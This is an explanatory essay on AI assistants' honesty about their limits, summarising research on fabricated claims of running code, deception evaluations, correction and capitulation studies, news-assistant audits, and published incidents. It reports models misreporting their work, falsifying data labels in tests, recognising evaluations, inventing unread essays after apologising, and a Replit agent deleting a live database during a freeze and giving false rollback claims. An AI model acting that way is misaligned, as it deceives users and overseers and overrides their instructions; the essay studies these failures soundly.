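Tests made up mostly of news questions that include dates may make models look more aware of their limits than they are in ordinary use. A better test would use undated questions, some whose answers have changed and some whose answers have not, and count warnings on both groups. A model that adds "this may be out of date" to every reply would do well on the first group but badly on the second. AbstentionBench includes some questions that depend on outdated information, but gpt-5-thinking's overall result of 53% also covers questions with false premises or missing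 details.

### Claims to have run code or checked a result

An assistant may write "I ran the tests and they all pass" when it has run nothing. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often made such claims. In one conversation the model wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, which it could not do. When users questioned these claims, the model often defended them.

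Transluce suggested that part of the cause was the way the software handled o3's reasoning. The model worked through a problem in hidden text, which the software dropped from later turns. When a user asked how it had reached a result, that reasoning was no longer in its input. The honest answer would have been that it couldn't tell, but a plausible story about running code was the more familiar kind of reply. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions, report unfinished tasks as complete, or "fabricate prior experiences".

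The coding test in the GPT-5 card measures this more systematically. gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of 11 types of obstacle, but its overall deception rate of 17% was the highest of its results on the three tests with a missing resource. Coding agents have more to misreport, because the summary of a long coding job may cover what the agent changed, which tests it ran and what it left unfinished, while a reply about a missing chart makes one main claim.

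OpenAI later reran the GPT-5 deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including one it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The coding test for GPT-6 Astra covers false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and work still running in the background. OpenAI found that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In the updated version of the test, its rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol.

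OpenAI chose those tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest replies. To test the models on something closer to everyday work, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or success, in 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's.

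That is a fall of 30%, much less than the fourfold drop on the selected tasks. The flags also cover problems other than false reports, so neither figure is a rate of false claims. Still, the comparison suggests that results on the hardest cases may overstate progress in routine work, where misstatements are smaller and perhaps harder to remove through training.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still engaged in serious misbehaviour less often than Sol, by a similar margin. This is reassuring, but a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning.

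Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task where it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. But at the highest reasoning setting, the possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in about half of all samples across Apollo's environments. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

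Apollo's objection seems weaker for the broken-search test. Although a model that suspects a test has a reason to mention the failed search, the only obvious reason for a model to hide it in ordinary use is that users and graders prefer complete answers. That preference is strong enough to matter, so only monitoring real conversations can show whether Astra's 1.6% also applies outside the test.

### Why limits in plain view still go unreported

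In principle, a model should be able to report an access limit much more easily than a gap in its factual knowledge. It can detect a failed search just by reading the error message in its input, and the input often lists the available tools too. Detecting that it can't recall someone's birthday requires a reliable internal signal that separates a memory from a guess, and some models lack one for some errors.

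Results for gpt-5-thinking fit this. Without web access, it answered 55% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, got 40% wrong and left about 5% unanswered, so it declined roughly one in nine of the questions it could not answer correctly. With the chart missing, 91% of its replies were free of deception. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on missing inputs. o3 had the same evidence that the chart was missing but usually answered as if it could see it, so a model also has to learn to use the evidence that makes an honest reply possible.

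OpenAI explains that training may teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. For example, a grader might see only a program and the model's summary of it. If the program works, falsely claiming to have run tests won't lower the grade and may make the summary look more thorough. Admitting that some tests could not be run might lower the grade. Over many tasks, this rewards the model for reporting checks whether or not it ran them.

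Training on ordinary text contributes to the same behaviour. People who write a summary of an article have nearly always read it, and programmers who post a fix usually report that it worked. A model trained to continue such text will tend to produce similar summaries and reports. Its training data contains far fewer summaries that begin by saying that the writer could not open the page.

Long tasks make this worse because the evidence may be far from where the model needs it. An agent might encounter an error in its third step and write its report after the sixtieth. By then, the input contains one short error message, many successful steps, and a plan that includes the failed step. A report based on the plan will leave out the failure. If the software has shortened or dropped earlier text, the error message may be gone.

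Telling a model its tools and the date therefore solves only part of the problem. A tool list shows what the model can call, but not whether a call will work, and it can go out of date if a user switches off web search mid-conversation. A system prompt can state that the model can't open links, which would help with the newspaper article, but it can't list every file that might be empty. None of this helps if the model has learned that a reply that looks complete is rewarded more than an accurate one.

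The software that runs a tool such as web search already records whether the search worked, and developers could show that record beside the model's reply. Users would then learn of a failed search even if the model never mentioned it. No such record exists for facts that have changed since training, so for those users still depend on the model's own warning or an up-to-date source.

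## Experiments on correction: acknowledging an error without changing the answer

When a user points out a wrong answer, or a false claim to have searched the web, the model often opens its reply with "You're right" and promises a corrected version. Researchers have tested whether that version is any better, but mostly by checking whether the model acknowledges the correction and whether its output changes. Few have recorded whether the model apologises.

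### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meta using two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each test was a short dialogue that began with an ambiguous request and clarified it in a later message. In one example, a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo has to tell engineers why a launch failed.

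The main set had 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, and the researchers wrote another 50 by hand. They ran about 7,160 trials in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies, including its own.

One of their measures is the acknowledgement–behaviour gap, the rate at which a model acknowledges corrections minus the rate at which it revises its output. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

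| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Gap in points | Acknowledged but not revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 | 0–5.7% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 | 3.1–6.7% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 | 7.1–13.6% |

In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their output in only 86.4% of cases. They therefore acknowledged a correction without revising in at least 7.1% of cases and at most 13.6%, the share they left unrevised. This was uncommon even in coding. In writing, the models often made the change without mentioning it, which does no harm. Across all tasks, the gap between acknowledgement and revision was modest, at +2.5 points for Pro and −3.3 for Flash.

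This was a gentle test, though, because the assistant's first reading of "review" was a reasonable guess and the user clarified it without complaining. A model may behave differently when a user says it invented something.

### What a revised answer keeps

A reply can count as revised and still contain parts of the old answer. Lin and colleagues use the term "old-hypothesis contamination" for words, ideas or structure that survive from an interpretation the user has ruled out. The second memo, for instance, lists what caused the failure but presents the failure as a learning moment, in the upbeat tone the assistant had chosen for the board. In code, a function might still take the inputs that the old interpretation required.

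On a graded scale, the average contamination score was 0.149 in writing and 0.213 in coding. Heavy contamination was rare: when the models had the full history, only 1.2% of replies scored 2 or higher. Coding also had the lowest success rate. In dialogues that began ambiguously, 24.4% of coding answers met the clarified request, compared with 69.3% in writing. Contamination can't be assumed to explain all of that difference, because the coding tasks may have been harder.

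The order of the messages mattered too. Given the same information, Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. Flash's rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. This fits the idea that a model commits to an early guess, but Lin and colleagues concede that the difference could also arise because models give some positions in a conversation more weight than others.

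To test the cause more directly, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions after the clarification and rebuild the answer from scratch. Average contamination fell from 0.100 to 0, and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. The percentages fit 40 trials per condition, which would mean 11 successes instead of 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall in contamination would come from a total of four points across 40 replies. They describe the test as a small check on the mechanism and do not offer the instruction as a general remedy.

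A related test, also small, had a similar result. Average contamination was 1.20 when the model answered the ambiguous request directly, 0.40 when it asked a clarifying question before answering, and zero when it asked and then wrote a fresh answer from the clarified request. Asking early prevented wrong commitments but did not remove every trace of the old interpretation.

Replacing the raw conversation with a summary raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. The higher success rate is consistent with what Huang and colleagues found when they condensed a model's past replies. In a separate check, 62.5% of the summaries presented an open question as settled. For example, a summary might record "memo for board meeting" without noting that this was only a guess.

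### Keeping wrong answers and giving up right ones

The user in those dialogues was always right. In real conversations people also object to correct answers, and a model that always accepts objections will then replace a right answer with a wrong one. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested both situations with 2,511 maths word problems that have a solution and 2,600 that don't, such as one that gives a negative number of crayons.

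They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which they call DeepSeek. After each answer, they tried three follow-ups in separate copies of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", whether the model was sure of the specific number it had given, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems. The table covers the problems that have a solution, and the ranges show how much the results varied across follow-ups.

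| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

DeepSeek corrected far more of its errors than GPT-4o did, but it lost more accuracy overall because most of its first answers were right and it abandoned many of them. Out of 1,000 solvable problems, it would get 950 right at first. After being asked "Are you sure?", it would keep about 538 of those right answers and correct at most 35 of its 50 errors, so its score would fall to about 570 even though the question contained no new information. GPT-4o's score would hardly change. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 37% for DeepSeek after a challenge, which doesn't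 fit the other rates, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

The correction rates for the most accurate models are based on few cases, because a model that gets 98% of 2,511 problems right makes only about 50 errors. The models made many more errors on problems without a solution. No model recognised more than 45% of these as unsolvable at first, and DeepSeek recognised only 18%. When challenged, GPT-4o repeated its wrong answer in 73% to 77% of cases and Phi-4 in 77% to 92%. Claude did better, switching to a correct reply in 34% to 46% of cases when the user only asked if it was sure.

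The models had often already noted that something was wrong. GPT-4o wrote that a negative number of crayons suggested an error in the problem, then treated the number as positive and answered 96. Claude noted an issue in 69.7% of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems, GPT-4o in 60.4% and Phi-4 in 42.2%. These rates are approximate because Lachenmaier and colleagues estimated them with a simple classifier that was 75% accurate. The remark about the crayons is better than silence because a reader who sees it can discount the 96, but GPT-4o still did not act on it.

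Suggesting 36 as the answer produced the opposite failure. Claude answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems, although no number could be right. Going by the published rates, it gave up about half of its correct replies. The same model kept 98% of its right answers to solvable problems, which it could check by redoing the calculation. With an unsolvable problem, a model might take the user's number as information missing from the question, which would make accepting it more reasonable. GPT-4o showed no tendency to accept the suggestion.

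Giving up a right answer is called capitulation, and it can look just like a successful correction, since either reply might begin "You're right, I apologise for the mistake" and end with a new number. A study that treated every changed answer as a correction and every unchanged one as a failure would therefore reward DeepSeek for abandoning hundreds of right answers and penalise GPT-4o for keeping its correct sums. Lachenmaier and colleagues recorded whether the answers were right, but not whether the models admitted a mistake, so their persistence rates don't measure how often models repeated an error after apologising. Those rates can include models that defended a wrong answer without ever promising to correct it.

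### Errors that models correct only in a user's text

GPT-4o's persistence raises the question of whether a model can recognise the error. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting identical errors in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue its own reply, which already begins with the false answer. Nobody points out the error in either version.

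The test covered fourteen open models that answer without a separate reasoning phase. It used 286 very simple questions, 1,313 school maths problems and 448 harder maths problems. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer despite the planted error.

| Where the error was | Simple questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
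| The model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calculates the "blind spot" by dividing the model's success rate at correcting errors in its reply by its success rate at correcting errors in the user's message, then subtracting the result from 1. A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model corrects only errors in the user's message. The average across models and datasets was 0.645. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, so the models evidently had much of the ability they needed but did not use it.

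The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. A model has to write something when the error is in the user's message, because it is starting a new reply. When its own reply already reads "The answer is 3", the text looks finished, and several models stopped there, which Tsui counts as a failure. Adding "Wait" may work partly because it makes stopping unnatural. The models also had not produced the errors themselves, and they could find it harder to recognise mistakes they make naturally than ones a researcher has planted.

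Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected errors in their own text more often than errors in the user's. Tsui traces this to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, only 5% to 10% of replies have a sentence that starts with a word such as "Wait" or "However". In collections generated by reasoning models, most examples contain at least one such word, and in two large collections the typical example has dozens or more. People who write example answers usually delete their false starts, so a model trained on the finished text gets few examples of a writer changing course. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets, and nobody in the study trained a model with and without such examples.

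Knowing that an answer is wrong also doesn't reveal which step caused the error. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records this as before 6 p.m. Every flight on the assistant's list is then wrong. If the user rejects one, the assistant can apologise and offer another, but each replacement will also be wrong until the assistant corrects the misreading.

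Researchers tested such failures with guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions, interpreted the replies and finally named an object. After a wrong guess, either the same model or a separate statistical method chose which earlier interpretation to check with the user. The statistical method reduced the average combined number of questions, checks and further wrong guesses during recovery by 41%. The model was therefore worse than the statistical method at locating its own mistakes. However, Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and a guessing game has a fixed list of possible answers, unlike most conversations.

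### Early guesses in longer conversations

A single misreading can affect many later turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For example, the user might begin a maths problem with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", then give the number of snowballs, how fast Jay makes them and how fast they melt in separate messages. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models.

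Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction was split across several messages instead of given all at once. Models kept about 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived in one message, so the splitting had not made the instructions much harder to understand. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could therefore still solve many of the tasks, but success depended much more on how each conversation went.

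Early answers seem to be part of the cause. In coding and maths, models averaged 30.9 when they first proposed a solution in the opening fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the final fifth. The tasks that prompt an early answer may differ from those that don't, so timing may not explain the whole difference. But correct programs were also 27% longer on average when the instruction was split across messages than when it was given in full. Laban and colleagues suggest that models keep building on their earlier attempts and fail to remove assumptions that later messages contradict.

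The simulated user supplied missing details and did not object to errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how models respond to complaints. It dates from 2025, and the strongest models it tested were o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models on a harder version, in which the user also revised details and switched between related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such changes.

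Most of that loss did not come from corrections. GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% when the user only revised two details, but switching tasks twice reduced its score to 87.5%. Two revisions lowered its score by three points on database queries, and its score rose slightly on a set of 50 software repairs. A leading model no longer seems to have much trouble when a user changes a request from New York to Brooklyn. These results are good evidence against the idea that models generally can't apply a correction, although the user was changing a request, not disputing something the model had asserted.

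Confusion about what the user wants does not easily explain the remaining losses. After two task switches, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries was 65%. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, it rose to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with no earlier conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across eight models. Telling a model the correct final request helped, but did not bring it back to the level it reached when the request came in a single message. In a set of 627 cases, the average score also fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more information that the user had replaced or withdrawn.

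### Why an error can come back

These results are consistent with old text causing the model's errors, as in the experiments that planted errors in a model's history. But in the small rollback test, an instruction to start again removed the measured effects of the wrong interpretation even though it was still in the conversation. If that result holds in larger tests, the errors depend on how the model uses its old answer as well as on whether that answer is present.

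Models may edit an answer when they should rewrite it from the start. Editing is often enough in writing, where changing a memo's audience may take only a few new sentences. In a program, an early assumption can affect the inputs, the stored data and the order of the steps, so a local change will leave some of it in place. This fits the higher contamination in coding and the longer programs that Laban and colleagues observed. It would also fit the invented newspaper summary, in which the assistant replaced the bus routes with the school closure but kept the form of a detailed report, so it had to supply a cause for the closure.

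Rebuilding would not have been enough there, though, because the assistant couldn't access the link and could only guess again. The unsolvable maths problems are the nearest experimental equivalent, since no number was right and the only good response was to stop giving numbers. In such cases a second attempt is a mistake, and asking the model to try harder encourages it to invent another answer. In Tsui's results, by contrast, the models were able to correct the error, and one word was often enough to get them to do so. The apology may be worded identically in both cases, so users can't use it to tell them apart.

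The apology may be a learned response to a complaint rather than a sign that the model has found its error. In post-training, a polite admission is easier to reward than a correction, which the grader would have to check. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but they do show that acknowledging an error and revising the answer are separate behaviours, because the Gemini models sometimes did each without the other.

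An acknowledgement can even misstate what it acknowledges. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) describes a coding session in which the user wanted to put off unifying a framework. The model replied "Got it", agreed that this was the right decision, and then listed the plan to unify it later among the things to abandon. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. The case is only suggestive, because it comes from Bensen's own work and nobody else checked how Bensen classified the results.

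A better test would include objections to right and wrong answers equally often and record how often the model apologised. If it apologised about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, the objection itself would probably be the trigger. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected 76,665 replies to challenges of this kind, so much of the data for such a test already exists. They found that a simple classifier could identify which model had written a first answer 59% of the time and a reply to a challenge 85% of the time. Models therefore seem to differ in how they typically respond to challenges, though this doesn't show that they typically apologise.

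Another likely cause is that nothing checks the promise against the result. A model usually writes "Here is the corrected version" before it has written that version, and ordinary chat software does not compare the new answer with the old one or with the user's complaint. A model with a reasoning phase can draft and check the correction before making the promise, which may help to explain the small blind spots that Tsui found. A reasoning phase does not guarantee a successful correction, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when Laban and colleagues split up their instructions. An experiment could measure how much the missing check matters by adding an automatic comparison between the promise and the output, then counting repeated errors.

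A promise about future conversations is even weaker. Saying "I won't make that mistake again" doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no effect on a new conversation unless the product stores a note and adds it to the model's input.

Starting again can nevertheless help, because it removes the wrong text. Laban and colleagues recommend it when a conversation has gone wrong, and advise users to gather their requirements into one message. Restarting without that step can take more turns than correcting the conversation. In the guessing games of Morosini and colleagues, restarting from nothing took about 42 further turns on average to reach the right answer, while removing or checking only the suspect interpretations took about 8. The restart had discarded everything the user had said except that the last guess was wrong. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to write the summary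 for the new conversation, but a summary can repeat the old misreading, so it is safer to check it before pasting it in.

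## Systems in use: audits, transcripts and incident reports

In most of the correction experiments, researchers wrote the user's messages and knew the right answer. People who use commercial products ask whatever they like, often without knowing whether the assistant has searched the web. Evidence about those products comes from audits, in which testers put a fixed set of questions to several assistants and count the errors, and from users who publish conversations that went wrong. An audit can give an error rate for its own questions. Published conversations often include what happened after the user complained, but they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur.

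### Finding the source of a news excerpt

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 3. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The testers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

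The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. Wrong answers rarely came with a warning. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts and never declined to answer. It expressed doubt in only 15 replies, so at least 119 of its 134 wrong answers (89%) contained no hedge.

Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered. Yet of the five tools with publicly named crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, it was also the only one that no publisher in the sample had blocked. ChatGPT always answered, even though some publishers had blocked it. Something other than a lack of access must therefore explain much of the pattern of refusals. Gemini, for example, declined queries that seemed to concern politics even when it had permission to read the article.

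The paid models Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 answered more queries correctly than their free equivalents but also got more wrong, because they declined fewer queries. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, since a developer who counted only correct answers would prefer the paid versions.

Many replies also cited pages that did not exist. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. A web address looks like proof that the tool has opened the page, so an invented address can mislead a reader much as a false "I have read the article" would.

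The audit is weaker evidence about whether the tools recognise when they can't open a page. Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away, but copies of their articles often appear on other sites, and some crawlers may ignore the request. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that it should not have been able to open. The Tow Center therefore had to infer what each tool couldn't access, whereas testers who withhold a file know what is missing. The center also ran each query only once and warns that a second run would probably give different answers.

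### News questions in 18 countries

A few months later, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on a more ordinary set of questions. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

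| Replies with a significant issue | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

A true answer could still count towards the 45%, for instance if it gave no source or cited a page that did not support it. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which gave them another way to make sourcing errors. Only 20% of replies had significant problems with accuracy, with the four assistants ranging from 18% to 22%.

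Quotations were a particular weakness. Of 1,053 replies that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. When the BBC asked why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity altered one quotation and gave two others that appear to be invented.

Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones from individual broadcasters, the assistants declined to answer only 17 (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. BBC/EBU cite a similar trend found by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Chatbots gave no answer to 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, by which time they had adopted live web search.

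Someone who asks how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup should get an answer, so a low refusal rate is not a fault in itself. The problem is wrong answers given without warning. Hedging was not one of the five criteria, so the report's evidence on it comes from the journalists' comments. One BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

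Some errors concerned facts that had changed. In late May 2025, about five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Gemini also told the Finnish broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

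The BBC could compare its part of the study with its own study from six months earlier. The share of replies with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance, because there were 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants and adapted its method, so it is hard to say how much the assistants themselves improved.

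### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 45% figure, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of people using the assistants for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

Newer audits examine how assistants handle misinformation and manipulation, so they can't show whether the 2025 error rates have fallen. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, especially when the questioning is gradual or sympathetic. In NewsGuard's tests of voice assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini advanced false claims about half the time (beSpacific, *ChatGPT and Gemini Fail to Stop their AI Voice Tools*). The models in the 2025 audits are now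 old, and OpenAI's own tests with a missing search tool suggest that its newer models are much more candid. None of these audits checks whether that holds in the finished products.

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several assistants about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that claims of a raid probably came from misinformation. Wired called these answers expected behaviour because the models' training data ended before the raid. The version of ChatGPT it tested had a cutoff of September 2024.

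CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. Its training data had almost certainly not changed in the meantime, so the center concluded that ChatGPT had failed to use its search tool the first time. Searching every time would be slow and expensive, so these products are designed to search only for some questions, selected automatically.

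One repeat isn't enough to draw a conclusion about ChatGPT, because there was far more coverage to find two days later, and OpenAI may have changed something after the first answers became public. The evidence is stronger for Perplexity, whose spokesperson told Wired that the product had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, that led it to use less computation on the answer.

The false denials came from a wrong belief about the present, which the assistants could have corrected with tools they already had. If a user had objected, an honest second reply would have started with a search. If the search found nothing, the assistant could have said that its training data ended in September 2024 and that it could not tell whether the raid had happened.

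### An essay behind a closed link

People have been publishing conversations like these since ChatGPT's first day. In a transcript from 30 November 2022, ChatGPT recommended orange juice as a substitute for tequila, saying that both were sweet, then apologised for being unclear and denied having suggested that tequila contains sugar. In January 2023 it told a writer for The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) about a study in which tweets raised citations by 9%, then admitted making the study up. The invented summary of Patel's article, which Willison reported in 2024, is another early example.

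In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation with ChatGPT that drew wide attention. Guinzburg (2025) explains in *Diabolus Ex Machina* that she had asked it to help her choose which of her essays to send to an agent. According to a summary accompanying a repost of her introduction, ChatGPT quoted lines she had not written. In *LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought ChatGPT had probably never read the links to her essays. It later called itself "careless and dishonest", but Marcus warned against treating this as a real confession, because the model was only predicting words that suited the conversation.

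*When The Oracle Lies* describes a clearer sequence. Its author had read an account that appears to be Guinzburg's and tried the same thing with GPT-4o. He or she sent a link to an essay called "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis. The link led to an intermediate page that hid the essay. ChatGPT replied that it had "pulled the article", then analysed an essay about a 1984 television film of the same name.

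The author objected that the essay did not mention the film, and asked whether ChatGPT had read the essay or guessed from the title. ChatGPT agreed that it had guessed, apologised, and added, "I've now read your real piece". It then described the essay as a reflection on grief for the author's dead brother, but the author has never had a brother.

The author objected again, asked where the second answer had come from, and pasted in the whole essay, which was about the emptiness of creating things with AI. This time ChatGPT gave a reasonable summary.

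The model repeated the failure here because it could not open the link. Only the user's complaint was new between the first answer and the second, and the model stopped inventing content once the text was in the conversation. An honest second reply would have been, "I still can't open that link. My first answer was a guess from the title, and I have not read your essay. Could you paste the text?"

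ChatGPT's explanation of its first mistake was probably right, but it isn't independent evidence, because the author had just suggested it. A model that tends to agree with complaints would have given the same explanation whether or not it was true. ChatGPT falsely claimed to have read the essay immediately afterwards, so even an accurate account of an error gave the author no reason to trust the next answer.

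### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, spent 12 days building a product with an AI coding agent sold by the company Replit. On day 8 the agent wrote an apology email at Lemkin's request, and he thought it contained lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware. On day 9 he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

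When Lemkin asked about this, the agent confirmed the deletion and listed what it had done. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as writing, "I violated your explicit trust and instructions." Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, a claim that could have led him to lose the data. But Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. According to a description that The Stack quotes, the rollback feature covers "any database changes", among other things.

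The agent disregarded an instruction when it deleted the database, and its claim about the rollback was either a wrong belief or an invention. An honest second reply would have said, "I deleted the live database during the freeze. I have not tested whether anyone can restore it, so I suggest checking the backups first and removing my access to the live system." Removing its access matters because the agent had already ignored one clear instruction, so a promise to obey the next would have given little assurance.

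This incident fits the definition of repetition after apology only loosely. There are no reports of the agent deleting a second database after admitting to the first deletion. Lemkin complained that the agent mixed its apologies and admissions with other false statements about its work and the state of the system. If those statements count as the same kind of error, it repeated its error.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes are sensible because they limit what the agent can do without relying on its assurances.

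Later accounts of the incident disagree on whether the data was recovered. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it, but *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the public AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "permanent data loss". The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Anyone counting serious incidents from such entries would need to check them against the original reports.

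### How typical the published cases are

People publish conversations because they are striking, and very popular products will produce striking failures even if the failures are rare. In early 2025 OpenAI told CJR that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. If each of them sent one link a week, and one conversation in 100,000 failed like the one about the memory-bank essay, there would be 4,000 such failures every week, far more than anyone has published.

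But published cases could also understate the problem, because an error that nobody notices leads to no complaint and no apology to publish. Patel, Guinzburg and the author of the memory-bank essay all asked about their own writing, so they could recognise an invention immediately. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes another author in the same position. Gemini summarised the themes of the author's forthcoming book fairly well, then produced invented quotations, supposedly from interviews the author had given to promote the book. Another reader might well have believed them.

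Transcripts also leave out much of what shaped the replies. Readers usually can't see the system prompt, the text the product has dropped from a long conversation, or anything it has stored about the user. Often they can't tell whether web search was on. The account of the memory-bank essay is better than most because the author names the model, links to the full conversation and explains what was wrong with the link.

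Even a perfectly recorded conversation is only one observation. If someone had picked one conversation at random and found this failure in it, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. The published cases were not chosen at random, so even that range does not apply to them. They do establish that a deployed assistant can apologise, claim to have read something and immediately invent its contents again.

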